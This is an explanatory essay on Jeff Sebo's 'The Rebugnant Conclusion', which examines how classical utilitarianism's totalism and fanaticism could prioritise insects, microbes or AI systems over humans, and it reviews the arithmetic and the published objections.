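# Jeff Sebo's "The Rebugnant Conclusion": Utilitarianism, Insects, Microbes and AI Systems

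## The question the paper asks and how its conclusion follows

In *The Rebugnant Conclusion* (2023), a paper in population ethics, Jeff Sebo examines what classical utilitarianism implies about insects, microbes and AI systems. Population ethics compares outcomes in which different numbers of individuals exist. Classical utilitarians hold that an act is right if it produces the greatest total of pleasure minus pain. Insects outnumber humans by at least a hundred million to one, so if insects can feel anything at all, they may have more pleasure and pain in total than humans do. Sebo asks what a utilitarian should do when choosing between a small population of large animals and a large population of small ones, and he answers that the small ones can take priority, at least in theory. The title puns on the "repugnant conclusion", the philosopher Derek Parfit's name for a similar implication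 about human populations.

Sebo is an American philosopher at New York University, where he teaches environmental studies and directs the Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy. According to his curriculum vitae (2025), Parfit sat on his doctoral dissertation committee. The paper came out in April 2023 in a special issue of *Ethics, Policy & Environment* on duties to wild animals, which Routledge also published as a book. Kyle Johannsen's introduction to the issue, *Positive Duties to Wild Animals*, lists the paper under an earlier subtitle, "Insects, Microbes, Aggregation, and Fanaticism", which did not yet mention AI systems. Most of the other contributors discuss what humans owe to wild animals that already exist, while Sebo also asks which animals humans should bring into existence.

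Sebo names three predecessors. In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed "welfare biology", the study of which animals have good and bad experiences and in what balance, and argued that suffering outweighs enjoyment in the wild. In 2010 the philosopher Oscar Horta used population dynamics to argue against the idyllic picture of nature, and in 2015 Brian Tomasik, who writes on reducing suffering, argued that wild animal suffering is important. All three wrote mainly about suffering. Sebo shares their willingness to count very small animals, but their pessimism is awkward for him because his conclusion needs those animals to be happy on balance.

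### What Sebo assumes

Classical utilitarianism, as Sebo sets it out, has three parts. Hedonism is the view that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. For a hedonist, knowledge is good or bad only according to the pleasure and pain it brings. Totalism is the view that one population is better than another if its total welfare is higher. Welfare is how well or badly a being's life goes for it, which for a hedonist means its pleasure and pain. A totalist cares about average welfare, or about who gets what, only indirectly. For example, giving $1,000 to a poor person usually raises total welfare more than giving it to a rich one, because the poor person usually benefits more. Maximisation is the view that an act is right only if nothing else the agent could do would have a better outcome.

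Sebo adopts this theory to keep a complicated problem manageable, and says he is not rejecting its rivals. He thinks most people should in practice follow a mixed theory that includes both rights and welfare. Utilitarians have reason to do so because respecting rights tends to promote welfare, and believers in rights because people sometimes need a decent level of welfare before their rights mean much. But he is not entirely neutral. In a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, *Should we widen our moral circles to include animals, insects, and AIs?* (2024), he said he thinks morality comes down to happiness and suffering in theory, and that rights, character and relationships join them in practice. He compared this to the way cars and cats are collections of particles, though nobody crosses a street by thinking about particles.

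He also makes three factual assumptions. One is that many beings might be sentient, meaning capable of experiences that feel good or bad. He thinks mammals are more likely to be sentient than insects, and insects more likely than microbes or current AI systems, but he does not put the probability at zero for any of them, because nobody has direct access to another mind and theories of consciousness disagree widely. On higher-order theories, which require a being to represent its own mental states, only some of these beings would be sentient, whereas on panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a basic feature of all matter, all of them would.

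Sebo also assumes that beings with larger brains and longer lives tend to have a greater capacity for welfare, meaning the amount of pleasure or pain they could experience. A more complex nervous system plausibly allows more feeling at a time, and a longer life allows more of it over time. He does not think that capacity follows neuron counts or lifespans in any simple way. This assumption makes each insect count for less, so without it the total welfare of insects would more easily exceed that of larger animals. It belongs in the argument because the distinctive problem is that small animals may have more welfare altogether even though each has less.

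The remaining assumption concerns tractability (whether people know how to help a given population and have the power to do it) and indirect effects, such as how helping humans today affects everyone who comes later. Both matter for what a utilitarian should do about the conclusion, but neither is used to derive it.

### Parfit's arithmetic

Parfit presented the repugnant conclusion in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick had a forerunner of the idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* quotes him as holding that population should grow past the point where average happiness is highest, until total happiness is highest. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit (2004) argued that if totalism is true, the existence of ten billion people with excellent lives would be worse, other things being equal, than the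 existence of some much larger number of people whose lives are all barely worth living. He asked readers to imagine those lives as painless and drab, containing only "muzak and potatoes".

Sebo reaches the same conclusion by small steps. He starts with one million people who have a million units of pleasure each. A second population has twice as many people with 999,999 units each, and many readers will prefer it because everyone is almost as happy and there is almost twice as much happiness in total. The next has four million people with 999,998 units each, the next eight million with 999,997, and so on until everyone has a single unit. In the table, P is the number of people when each has three units.

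| People | Units each | Total units | Total compared with the step before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000,000 | 1 trillion | – |
| 2 million | 999,999 | 1.999998 trillion | × 1.999998 |
| 4 million | 999,998 | 3.999992 trillion | × 1.999998 |
| … | … | … | … |
| P | 3 | 3P | × 1.5 |
| 2P | 2 | 4P | × 1.33 |
| 4P | 1 | 4P | × 1 |

Each step doubles the number of people and takes one unit from everyone. If people have *w* units before the step, the total changes by a factor of 2(*w* − 1)/*w*. This factor is nearly 2 when *w* is large and still 1.8 when *w* is 10, but it drops quickly at the bottom of the scale, where one unit is a large share of what each person has. The last step takes each person from two units to one, so the total stays exactly the same, although Sebo writes that the last population still has nearly twice as much pleasure as the one before it. Parfit had already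 pointed out that doubling a population raises the total only if each life in the larger population is more than half as happy as each life in the smaller one.

The slip does not damage the argument. The first population has a million people with a million units each, or one trillion units in total, so a trillion and one people with one unit each would already have a higher total. Sebo's sequence goes far beyond that, since doubling a million people 999,999 times gives a number with more than 300,000 digits. A reader who accepted each step only because it raised the total could refuse the last one and stop at two units per person, but that is hardly a comfortable result when people in the original population had a million each.

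*Population Ethics and Indeterminacy*, a blog post from Oxford's Uehiro Centre, gives a cleaner sequence, in which each population is 100 times larger than the one before and its members have 99.9 per cent of the quality of life. Every step therefore multiplies the total by the same factor, 99.9. With either sequence, we can conclude from the individual steps that the last population is better than the first only if "better than" is transitive, meaning that if B is better than A and C is better than B, then C is better than A. Utilitarians are already committed to transitivity because they rank populations by a single number. Someone who only finds each step attractive has to accept it as a further premise.

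Arrhenius and Andersson (2022), in *The Repugnant Conclusion*, point out that this puzzle arises not only for utilitarianism but for every moral theory on which welfare matters at least when other things are equal, which includes most moral theories people hold. Sebo likewise claims that his own problem extends beyond utilitarianism, because anyone who accepts a duty to help others, or a duty not to harm them, will sometimes have to choose between a few large animals and a great many small ones.

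### From people to ants

The arithmetic is the same whether or not the units of pleasure belong to people. If pleasure is the only good, and a population is better when it has more of it, then a trillion and one ants with one unit each are better than the million very happy humans, for the same reason that a trillion and one drab humans are. The rebugnant conclusion is that if people have to choose between bringing about a human population and an ant population, and the ants would have more pleasure in total, they should bring about the ants, all else being equal. Sebo made the same point with elephants in the Clearer Thinking interview, saying that a single elephant may be capable of a much richer life than a single ant, but some number of happy ants may still have a better future than a billion happy elephants.

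Replacing the humans with ants requires a common scale for an ant's pleasure and a person's, which is harder to establish than a scale for humans alone. Hedonism provides one by treating both pleasures as amounts of the same thing. The lives of Parfit's low-welfare humans fall far short of what a human life can be, whereas an ant with one unit of pleasure may have as good a life as an ant can have. The ant version therefore need not involve anyone living below their potential, though this may not make it easier to accept, since the humans are gone.

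Insects may be numerous enough for Sebo's conclusion to matter outside a thought experiment. His paper gives no insect figures, but the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) provide some in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review essay that discusses his work. They estimate that there are about 10¹⁹ insects. They then suppose that an insect has at least one millionth of the average human's capacity for good and bad experience, which they consider a not unreasonable scientific view, at least for many insects. On these figures, insects together have the capacity of at least ten trillion humans, which is 1,250 times the actual human population of about eight billion.

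Nobody has measured that millionth, but the result would hold even if the true figure were much smaller. In the interview, Sebo estimated that one to ten quintillion insects are alive at any time. At a millionth, the low end of that range still gives a ratio of 125 to 1. At the high end, the two sides balance only if an insect has less than a billionth of a human's capacity. Insects' short lives make less difference than one might think, because the estimate is for insects alive at any one moment. Counting whole lives would mean less welfare per insect but many more insects. The calculation assumes that insects are sentient. A utilitarian who is unsure can multiply by the probability that they are. The same method also applies to far less likely candidates such as microbes, an implication Sebo calls "Pascal's bugging".

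A larger gap between this calculation and the rebugnant conclusion is that the conclusion follows only if the insects have net positive welfare, meaning more pleasure than pain. The ratio compares capacities for welfare, which include the capacity for pain as well as pleasure, so it measures how much could be at stake in insect lives but not whether those lives are good. Sebo lists net positive welfare among the conditions that would have to hold in the real world.

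With numbers like these, the result depends almost entirely on whether the average insect's experience is positive or negative. Suppose it were positive by 0.08 per cent of the insect's capacity. Insects would then have as much net pleasure as eight billion humans at their full capacity. If it were instead negative by one per cent, and humans enjoyed half of their capacity, insect misery would be 25 times as great as human happiness, and a utilitarian would have a powerful reason to want fewer insects. These percentages are invented, but it is uncertain which side of zero the average insect falls on. Many small animals have great numbers of offspring, most of which die young, and Johannsen writes that what is known about wild animal reproduction suggests that most sentient beings born may not have lives worth living.

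The condition applies only to creating animals. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong instead use their figures to argue that caring for existing insects might turn out to be humanity's highest ethical priority. That claim does not require insects to be happy. If their lives are mostly pain, a utilitarian has no reason to create more of them, but more reason to relieve the pain of those already alive.

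## Why Sebo accepts the conclusions in theory and limits them in practice

Sebo thinks it is better for utilitarians to accept the rebugnant conclusion than to avoid it by giving up hedonism, totalism or maximisation. He argues that people's feeling that the conclusion is wrong is poor evidence against it. He also thinks that accepting it in theory changes less in practice than one might fear, because utilitarians have good reasons to put humans first for now.

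### Why the conclusion might seem wrong even if it were right

Sebo points out that every moral theory has some implications that people find implausible, so he looks for the theory whose implications are least implausible. He applied this to population ethics in an interview recorded in autumn 2023 for the 80,000 Hours podcast. It seems equally bad if a great many small beings or a few very large ones can matter more than humans, but it is hard to find a non-arbitrary principle on which humans always matter more than both. On balance, he still finds it most plausible that the world with the most happiness is best, though he described himself as uncertain.

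Sebo adds that people would be inclined to reject the rebugnant conclusion whether or not it was true. They have an interest in rejecting it because they would lose their priority. They are prone to speciesism, a bias in favour of their own species and, in Sebo's account, of animals that resemble it, with large eyes, fur, four limbs and only a few young at a time. They are used to the status quo and benefit from it. They also suffer from scope insensitivity, which means they feel hardly any difference between a large number and a vastly larger one, such as a billion ants and a quintillion.

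This argument weakens the evidence against the conclusion without providing evidence for it. The biases also do not explain every case equally well. Parfit's original version involves only humans, so speciesism cannot explain why it seems repugnant. Self-interest is not a factor when the choice is between elephants and ants, yet Sebo admitted to 80,000 Hours that even then he shares the intuition that a vast insect population is not better off than a much smaller elephant one. Scope insensitivity is the only bias on his list that could plausibly distort judgment in all these cases, so the argument depends heavily on it. A critic can reply that she understands the numbers but objects to adding up tiny pleasures at all.

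Sebo also has an argument that does not depend on psychology. He thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if the best possible population turned out to be a moderately large number of moderately large beings like us. A few enormous beings with very rich lives might see a future full of humans as Parfit's repugnant conclusion. To insects, the same humans might look like "utility monsters", Robert Nozick's term for imagined beings who gain so much from resources that utilitarianism would give them everyone else's. Humans regard populations like their own as normal, but other kinds of beings might regard theirs the same way.

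In an interview for Vox, *What's more likely to be sentient* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel argued to Sebo that the rebugnant conclusion was a reason to reject utilitarianism, because humans are biologically built to look after themselves and a moral theory should not ignore that. Sebo replied by comparing other species to people in other nations and future generations. Those people's combined interests outweigh ours, all else being equal, but we may favour ourselves to some extent because of our relationships and the limits on what we can do. He thinks that considering the welfare of distant strangers is still a useful corrective, and that humans should treat their duties to other species in the same way.

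The analogy answers Samuel's worry about human nature fairly well, since it leaves room for partiality. It is less useful against the view that species membership matters in itself, because foreigners and future people are human. Sebo also limits what partiality can justify. He told Clearer Thinking that he may feed his own family before yours, but may not kill your family for food when rice and beans are available. If his family has an itch while yours has migraines, he added, perhaps he should help yours.

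Sebo also replied to Samuel with a hypothetical case in which humans share the world with a great many insects and a small number of advanced AI systems. The insects have the most welfare in total, the AI systems have the most on average, and humans are in between on both counts. The insects therefore take priority if total welfare decides whose interests come first, and the AI systems do if average welfare decides. Switching from totals to averages would not restore human priority. Sebo designed the case to have this result, and it doesn't challenge people who reject both standards, but it does show that totalism is not the only view that threatens human priority.

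### From the mugger to the microbe

The small animals discussed so far have a reasonable chance of being sentient. Samuel quoted Sebo's estimate for insects as 20 to 40 per cent. In the paper, Sebo says the real test for utilitarians is a large enough population of beings that each have, say, a one in a hundred million chance of being sentient.

Sebo bases the problem on "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2007. In Sebo's version, a mugger asks for $10 today and promises to return $20 tomorrow. If the victim thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of getting the $20, the expected return is only $2, and he should keep his money. But the mugger keeps raising the offer. Suppose he multiplies the promised sum by ten each time and the victim halves the probability. At $200 and 5 per cent, the expected return is $10, equal to the price. At $2,000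 and 2.5 per cent, it is $50, and on standard decision theory the victim should pay. The trick works only if the promises grow faster than the probability shrinks. If the victim divided the probability by ten each time, the expected return would stay at $2.

Utilitarians face the same arithmetic when they consider a tiny chance of bringing about an enormous number of happy people in the far future. Sebo's microbes are a variation on this. The future people would certainly be sentient but will probably never exist, whereas the microbes certainly exist but are probably not sentient. In both cases a utilitarian multiplies three numbers:

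expected welfare = number of beings × probability that they are sentient × welfare of each if sentient

A large enough population can make up for a low probability of sentience and a small amount of welfare per sentient individual, however low these are, as long as neither is zero. Pascal's bugging is the implication that such a population can take priority. In one of Sebo's examples, people must choose between creating some number of mammals, a quintillion times as many insects, and a septillion times as many microbes, which is a million microbes for every insect. If a microbe were a thousand times less likely than an insect to be sentient, and would have a hundredth as much welfare if sentient, the microbes would still have ten times as much expected welfare as the insects.

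The one-in-a-billion probability in this calculation is the chance that microbes in general are sentient, not the share of microbes that are. Most likely none are, so a utilitarian who puts microbes first will almost certainly help nobody. Adding more microbes to the calculation increases the possible benefit but not the chance that anyone benefits.

Sebo accepts this conclusion too, again because human bias and ignorance would make Pascal's bugging seem absurd even if it were correct. He concedes that one could instead reject the fanaticism in standard decision theory, which lets a tiny chance of a huge benefit outweigh a modest benefit that is certain. He told 80,000 Hours that some philosophers who work on risk would give a little consideration to every risk above zero, while others would ignore risks below a threshold, which they put anywhere between one in 10,000 and one in 10 quadrillion.

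Sebo resists the easiest way to avoid prioritizing microbes, which is to say that they have no chance of being sentient. He finds it more plausible that each microbe's expected welfare is so low that larger animals still have more in total. Whether they do depends on how many of each there are and how much welfare each individual can be expected to have.

### What the neuron count implies

The paper offers one number, an estimate from Eukaryote Writes Blog's *How many neurons are there?* (2018) that there are between 10²³ and 10²⁴ neurons on Earth. Georgia Ray calculated this by multiplying estimates of animal populations by the number of neurons in a typical member of each. Humans have about 86 billion neurons each, or 7 × 10²⁰ altogether. If every neuron added the same capacity for welfare, other animals would outweigh humans in expectation once their probability of being sentient passed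 0.7 per cent on the lower estimate, or 0.07 per cent on the higher one.

Ray found that most of these neurons belong to fish, small land arthropods and nematodes (tiny roundworms). Her nematode figures rested partly on old and patchy surveys, but a newer count supports them. Van den Hoogen, Geisen and Crowther's *Global soil nematode abundance under current and future climate scenarios* gives a 2019 estimate of 4.4 × 10²⁰ nematodes in the world's surface soils, or 55 billion per human. This is about 50% more than Ray's figure for soil. A well-studied species of average size has 302 neurons, so soil nematodes would have about 1.3 × 10²³ neurons in total, not counting any nematodes on the ocean floor. The last column of the table gives the probability of sentience at which each group alone would match humans, assuming equal welfare per neuron.

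| Group | Neurons | Probability needed to match humans |
|---|---|---|
| Fish | 0.4–1.5 × 10²³ | 0.5–1.7% |
| Land arthropods | 0.6–2 × 10²³ | 0.35–1.2% |
| Soil nematodes, 2019 count | 1.3 × 10²³ | 0.5% |
| All nonhuman animals | 1–10 × 10²³ | 0.07–0.7% |

The estimates are rough. Ray's totals run as high as 3 × 10²⁴ in one part of the post, which would lower the final threshold to about 0.02 per cent. She also found that the Smithsonian's figure of 10¹⁹ "insects" came from surveys in which most of the animals were springtails and mites, which are not insects, so the figure should be described as a count of arthropods.

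These thresholds are not very Pascalian. If we count by neurons, small animals outweigh humans at ordinary probabilities of sentience. Sebo told Clearer Thinking that all vertebrates are more likely than not to be sentient, and at 50 per cent, fish alone would have at least 30 times the expected welfare of humans. But at the one-in-a-hundred-million chance that Sebo called the real test, soil nematodes do not produce a case of Pascal's bugging, because humans would have about 500,000 times as much expected welfare as all of them combined.

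We should not rely much on neuron counts either. Sebo doubts that capacity for welfare follows neuron count in any simple way, and he uses the count only as some reason to think that very small animals could carry a lot of weight. Two possible rules, neither known to be correct, give very different results. If capacity is proportional to neuron count, one human has the capacity of about 285 million nematodes. If capacity instead rises with the square of the count, all the nematodes in the soil together have the capacity of about 5,400 humans, even if they are certainly sentient.

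Nematodes are also an odd example of a microbe. Sebo introduces them in a discussion of microbe populations, and most are too small to see easily, but they are animals with nervous systems. Bacteria have no neurons, so this method would assign them no welfare, however many there are. The paper gives no comparable figure for bacteria.

### The practical limits

Having accepted both conclusions in theory, Sebo gives three reasons why utilitarians may not have to act on them soon.

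One practical limit is tractability. People know roughly how to create more humans and other large animals and give them good lives. They could create more insects just as easily, but they have little idea how to make those insects happy. Sebo thinks this justifies giving humans more priority at present, though he does not regard it as decisive, because knowledge and power can grow. He argues that a utilitarian can leave microbes out of the calculation if people have no relevant knowledge or power, but has to include them if people have even very little, which may or may not change the answer.

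Another reason is that what happens to humans in the near term will probably determine how many sentient beings can exist later and how well they can live. A utilitarian may therefore do more good by helping humans now, even if insects currently have more welfare. This reasoning is still far from common sense, as Sebo admits, because humans get priority partly for their ability to look after an enormous future population, most of which may not be human.

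The remaining reason is doubt about whether small animals have good lives, since so many of them die young. Suppose that a female lays 1,000 eggs and that, in a stable population, two of her offspring survive to breed. If all 1,000 can feel something, the average life is worth living only if each survivor's net welfare is more than 499 times as great as the net suffering of each one that dies young. The balance would be much better if most of the young died before they could feel anything, but nobody knows whether they do.

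For these reasons, Sebo guesses that utilitarianism will not require humans to prioritise creating small animals in the near future. But a utilitarian should still take these animals into account, even when unsure whether their lives are good, because farming, deforestation and construction all change how many of them exist. A policy that creates more of them is better to that extent if their lives are good on balance, and worse if their lives are bad.

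Sebo also thinks that utilitarians should not go through life calculating harms and benefits. He explained to Clearer Thinking why the mixed theory he recommends in practice should produce more welfare. Rights protect others from people who would skew the calculation in their own favour. Good character leads people to treat others well when they have no time to reason, and caring relationships and just institutions encourage good behaviour from outside. He therefore suggests that nobody should rely on classical utilitarian reasoning alone to make high-stakes decisions, such as which species should inherit the Earth.

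Sebo thus treats human bias as a reason to distrust both the intuition that humans come first and our calculations, including any that imply we should override that intuition. These claims are consistent, since people can be bad at both intuition and calculation. But they leave a utilitarian with an uncomfortable amount of discretion over when to trust the calculations.

### A warmer world with more small animals

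Climate change is Sebo's main example of how the theory and its limits might work together. Most people think it is bad because of what it will do to humans, but it will also affect other animals, some of which will flourish. Sebo stresses that it is only a possibility that a warmer world will have a higher ratio of small animals to large ones. Small animals could spread towards the poles, and some larger animals could shrink. There might then be more animals, with more welfare in total but less on average.

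If those animals had good lives, climate change would be a real case of the rebugnant conclusion. If they had bad lives, it would make the world worse by creating more of them. Either way, if small animals had more expected welfare than large ones during this period, a utilitarian would have to judge its climate mainly by the effects on small animals.

The evidence for such a shift is thin. Sebo cites Bebber and colleagues on crop pests moving towards the poles, and Weeks and colleagues on North American migratory birds getting smaller. We cannot infer from either trend what will happen to the total number of small animals. Warming may even reduce the number of nematodes, the most abundant animals on Earth. Van den Hoogen and colleagues place 38 per cent of soil nematodes in sub-Arctic regions and only 21 per cent in the tropics. This distribution does not prove that warming would reduce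 their numbers, but it gives some reason to doubt that warming would increase them.

Sebo thinks a utilitarian might have to oppose warming even if it increased total welfare for a while, because it could make humanity less likely to survive and to spread happiness beyond the Earth. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that warming adds a fixed amount of welfare every year for 1,000 years, and that humanity, if it survives, will add the same amount every year for a billion years. An extra one-in-a-million risk of human extinction would then cancel the gain from warming.

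The utilitarian can thus agree with everyone else that climate change is bad, but her argument multiplies a small probability by the value of an enormous future. The same reasoning persuaded the mugger's victim to hand over $10. The argument also assumes that the future would be good on balance. Sebo acknowledges that utilitarians may avoid one "repugnant" conclusion partly by embracing another.

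### What he asks for now

Sebo's immediate demands are much more modest than his theory. He wants people to build the knowledge, power and political will to improve the world for humans and other sentient beings, so that they are ready if they ever face a choice like the ones in his paper. Sebo (2022) had already argued in *Moral Circle Explosion* that quintillions of beings deserve at least some moral consideration, but he doesn't ask anyone to treat them as equals of humans. He told Vox that he tries to carry stray insects out of his home and that, if he has to kill one, he would rather crush it than poison it. He does this partly for the insect and partly because the habit teaches him to see insects as beings that might matter. He would also like to see insecticides that cause less suffering and buildings that keep people and insects apart.

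Sebo recommends starting with policies that help both humans and other animals, and using them to learn more and to build institutions that can do more later. He told 80,000 Hours that ending factory farming, deforestation and the wildlife trade would profoundly benefit human and nonhuman populations. He would regard it as "a wonderful victory" if humans eventually became able to put other beings first without neglecting themselves.

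Deforestation is a harder case than the other two. Clearing a forest changes the number of insects and other small animals that live there, and by Sebo's reasoning this counts in favour of clearing it if their lives are bad and against it if they are good. There may be ample reason to save forests for the sake of humans, larger animals and the climate. But a utilitarian cannot say whether saving forests benefits small animals without knowing much more about how those animals live, which Sebo wants people to research.

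## Objections to the theory and to the practical limits

Some critics think the rebugnant conclusion is so implausible that it refutes utilitarianism. Others accept much of Sebo's reasoning but doubt that his practical limits protect humans as well as he suggests.

### Whether the conclusion refutes the theory

Sigal Samuel objects in Vox that a moral theory should not ignore humans' built-in drive to look after themselves. This objection applies only to what a theory can demand of humans, whereas the rebugnant conclusion starts as a claim about which population would be better. A utilitarian could admit that humans will never bring themselves to choose the ants and still think the ants would be the better choice. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine a visitor from space who has to balance the interests of every being on Earth that might be sentient, and they think it far from clear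 that the visitor would put humans first. An appeal to human nature would carry no weight with this visitor.

Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Yayflies and Rebugnant Conclusions*, attacks the ranking itself. He borrows his example from Ned Beauman's novel *Venomous Lumpsucker*, in which a breeder engineers gnats for pleasure. The adult "yayflies" have no mouths. They fly towards the horizon in ecstasy for a few hours and die. Schwitzgebel supposes that there is only a 0.1 per cent chance that they are sentient, and that each would have a millionth of the pleasure in a human lifetime if they are. He also supposes that the resources that keep one human alive for a day could produce 100 million yayflies, and he rounds a human life up to 100,000 days. The expected pleasure from spending one human's resources on yayflies is then:

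0.001 × 100,000,000 per day × 100,000 days × 0.000001 = 10,000 human lifetimes

Schwitzgebel gives the answer as 1,000, but his figures multiply to 10,000. With a more realistic human life of 30,000 days, the result would be 3,000. At 10,000 to one, the yayflies would break even with the human if their chance of being sentient were one in ten million.

The boldest of these assumptions is the figure of one millionth. A millionth of 100,000 days is 2.4 hours, so Schwitzgebel is supposing that a sentient yayfly gets as much pleasure from its short flight as an average person gets from 2.4 hours of life. That is a lot of pleasure for an insect, even one designed for joy. Yet if the true amount were a thousand times smaller, the yayflies' total pleasure would still be ten times the human total.

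The yayfly example is awkward for Sebo because it removes his doubt about whether insects have good lives. The adults, at least, are happy by design. But each yayfly carries hundreds of eggs, and in a stable population of females that reproduce alone, only one egg per mother can grow into another mother. Unless the breeder destroys the rest before they can feel anything, Beauman's system has the same problem of early death as the wild. Schwitzgebel stipulates that the system works, and invites readers who dislike the result to consider that classical utilitarianism might be mistaken.

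The blogger Matthew Adelstein, the philosopher Michael Huemer and the economist Bryan Caplan have debated how much such a reaction should count. They use Sebo's term differently than he does. In *Ethics and Insecticide*, a transcript of Adelstein's conversation with Huemer, the "rebugnant conclusion" is that the treatment of insects is the most important moral issue. Adelstein means the insects that humans already affect. He thinks their lives are mostly bad and wants fewer of these insects to exist, whereas Sebo's conclusion calls for creating happy ones.

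Adelstein takes 300 billion as a conservative estimate of how many insects die each second. He supposes a one per cent chance that insects are conscious and, if they are, a one per cent chance that they are one per cent as conscious as humans. If the badness of a death is proportional to consciousness, these insect deaths are equivalent in expectation to 300,000 human deaths per second, compared with about two actual human deaths. Huemer doubted that insects feel anything. He said that their brains are roughly a millionth the size of ours and that he had read of insects that keep eating or mating after a mortal injury. But he allowed that a small chance of something hugely important might still have to count.

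In *Reflections on Ethical Vegetarianism, Part 1*, Caplan concedes that Adelstein made a better case than Huemer on insect consciousness, but still rejects the conclusion. If it is wrong to cause enormous suffering to build a swimming pool, then it is wrong to cause enormous suffering to ants to build one. Caplan finds it overwhelmingly plausible that doing this to ants is permissible, so he rejects the general principle that causing enormous suffering to build a pool is wrong. He holds instead that the suffering of creatures with low intelligence is vastly less bad than that of intelligent ones.

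In *Bryan Caplan Replied To Me On Bugs*, Adelstein answers by supposing that scientists discover that every square inch of wall is in agony. Living in houses would then be terrible, and nobody could defend it by saying that it had always seemed harmless, because people formed that judgment without knowing about the walls. He thinks the same is true of insects, where the conclusion is surprising because of the facts and not because of the moral premise that whatever causes most of the world's suffering is very bad. On intelligence, he points out that someone on fire is not reasoning about anything, so it is hard to see why an ability to reason would make the pain worse.

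This reply works well for the case of ants and swimming pools, since most people who think nothing of killing ants also assume that ants feel nothing, but it helps Sebo less. Someone comparing a world of happy ants with a world of happy humans already has all the facts, because the example stipulates that the ants have more pleasure in total, and she may still prefer the humans. A defender then has to explain her preference as bias, as Sebo does. As some evidence for one such bias, Adelstein notes that people support spending about the same amount to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000.

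### Which premise could go

A critic who treats the conclusion as a refutation still has to decide which part of the theory it refutes: hedonism, totalism or maximisation.

Dropping maximisation changes the least. It would satisfy Samuel, because nobody would then have a duty to bring about the best possible world, but the world of ants would still be the best one.

Rejecting totalism is a more fundamental response, but the alternatives have trouble with animals too. On a "critical level" view, a life adds value to the world only if its welfare is above some threshold. A threshold high enough to exclude Parfit's drab human lives would probably also exclude the happiest possible mouse. A separate, lower threshold for mice would again allow a vast mouse population to outweigh a smaller population of happy humans. The philosopher Patrick Williamson has used animals to argue against such views,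 whether the threshold is the same for all species or different for each.

Someone who rejects hedonism might say that human and ant well-being are not comparable at all, a view Sebo notes with a reference to Christine Korsgaard. Or she might say that they are comparable but human lives contain better things than pleasure. Gary O'Brien's *Totalism, Animals, and the Repugnant Conclusion* (2024) examines the implications of the second view. O'Brien discusses Sebo's paper directly and thinks that the animal version of Parfit's problem is much harder to dismiss in practice than the human one.

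Totalists have usually been able to say that Parfit's conclusion has no bearing on what anyone should do in practice. The Earth probably could not support enough people. Of 65 estimates of its capacity, most were between 8 and 16 billion, and only one was as high as a trillion. Huemer has also argued that the human population with the highest total welfare would be fairly happy anyway, since crowding people into misery lowers the total. A state that tried to force people to have the necessary children would also make them unhappy and violate their rights.

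O'Brien argues that these escapes mostly fail for small animals. Fish farms raised at least 51 billion fish in 2017, and other farms at least 250 billion crustaceans, so enormous populations are possible, although keeping them happy would be harder. Mice can have good lives, but they have far less welfare over a lifetime than humans, so replacing humans with mice would raise total welfare while lowering the average. A breeder can also control mouse reproduction without overriding anyone's plans. O'Brien concedes that devoting the world to mice would require an unlikely global agreement, but a committed totalist could still start breeding them at home.

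O'Brien's main idea is "efficiency of welfare production", meaning how much welfare a species produces from a given amount of resources. A human eats about 1.8 kilograms of food a day and a mouse three grams, so one human's food would feed 600 mice. O'Brien assumes that a mouse can feel a quarter as much as a human at any moment, which makes mice 150 times as efficient as humans with food. If they felt only a hundredth as much, they would still be six times as efficient. On these assumptions, the best world is full of contented domesticated mice, with just enough humans to look after them. Unlike with ants, hardly anyone doubts that mice are sentient.

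O'Brien's figure of a quarter is an educated guess based on work by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, which put the range of feeling in pigs at slightly over half the human range and in chickens at a third. A range includes pain as well as pleasure, so we cannot infer from it how happy a captive mouse would be. O'Brien also treats resources as interchangeable between species. Mice cannot live in the sea, so a planner who wanted the most welfare would probably keep several kinds of animals, each using resources the others could not.

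If pleasures such as music and philosophy are worth vastly more than a mouse's, humans become the most efficient species. The planner should then pave over the wilderness to make room for more people. O'Brien finds this world unappealing too, because it has little room for wild animals or many different species. A totalist who gives up hedonism may avoid a world full of ants only by accepting one with almost nothing but people. Giving up hedonism also doesn't settle the question of existing insects. Adelstein has given it up and now thinks that other things besides pleasure are good for a person, but he still considers insect pain the world's largest problem.

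Sebo says that abandoning utilitarianism would not end the difficulty either. He had already claimed in *Moral Circle Explosion* that a much wider moral circle would force many moral theories to change. He is right that these theories face the question, but they can answer it differently. A believer in rights can say that one human comes before any number of ants, and a duty not to harm existing ants implies nothing about creating more of them.

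An anonymous reader of *Yayflies and Rebugnant Conclusions* thought the conclusion follows from much less than utilitarianism: pleasure is good for those who feel it, promoting welfare is important, and more welfare is better. The last premise is close to totalism, though, if "more" includes the welfare of beings who would otherwise never exist. People who want to make existing beings happy, but see no need to make more happy beings, can reject that premise. They would still have to deal with Adelstein's conclusion, but not with Sebo's.

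Some non-utilitarians put humans first because of their rationality or emotional depth. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that if these qualities justify priority over insects, a possible future being with more of them could have priority over us. Non-utilitarians could avoid this conclusion by claiming that only one threshold matters and that humans are just above it, but that would be suspiciously convenient.

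### Whether every chance of sentience counts

A utilitarian could block Pascal's bugging by rejecting fanaticism about tiny probabilities. Sebo cites the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson's 2022 defence of fanaticism but does not discuss its argument.

Wilkinson's argument resembles Parfit's sequence of populations. Most people would accept a slightly lower chance of a benefit if the benefit became much larger. Suppose that each step multiplies the benefit by ten and its probability by 0.99. No single step looks unreasonable, but after 1,833 steps the probability has fallen from certainty to less than one in a hundred million, the level that Sebo calls the real test for utilitarians. If "better than" is transitive, this tiny chance of an enormous benefit is better than the certainty of a modest one. To avoid that conclusion, one must reject at least one step and hold that a small drop in probability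 outweighs a tenfold increase in the benefit. A rule that ignores every chance below one in 10,000 rejects the step that crosses that threshold.

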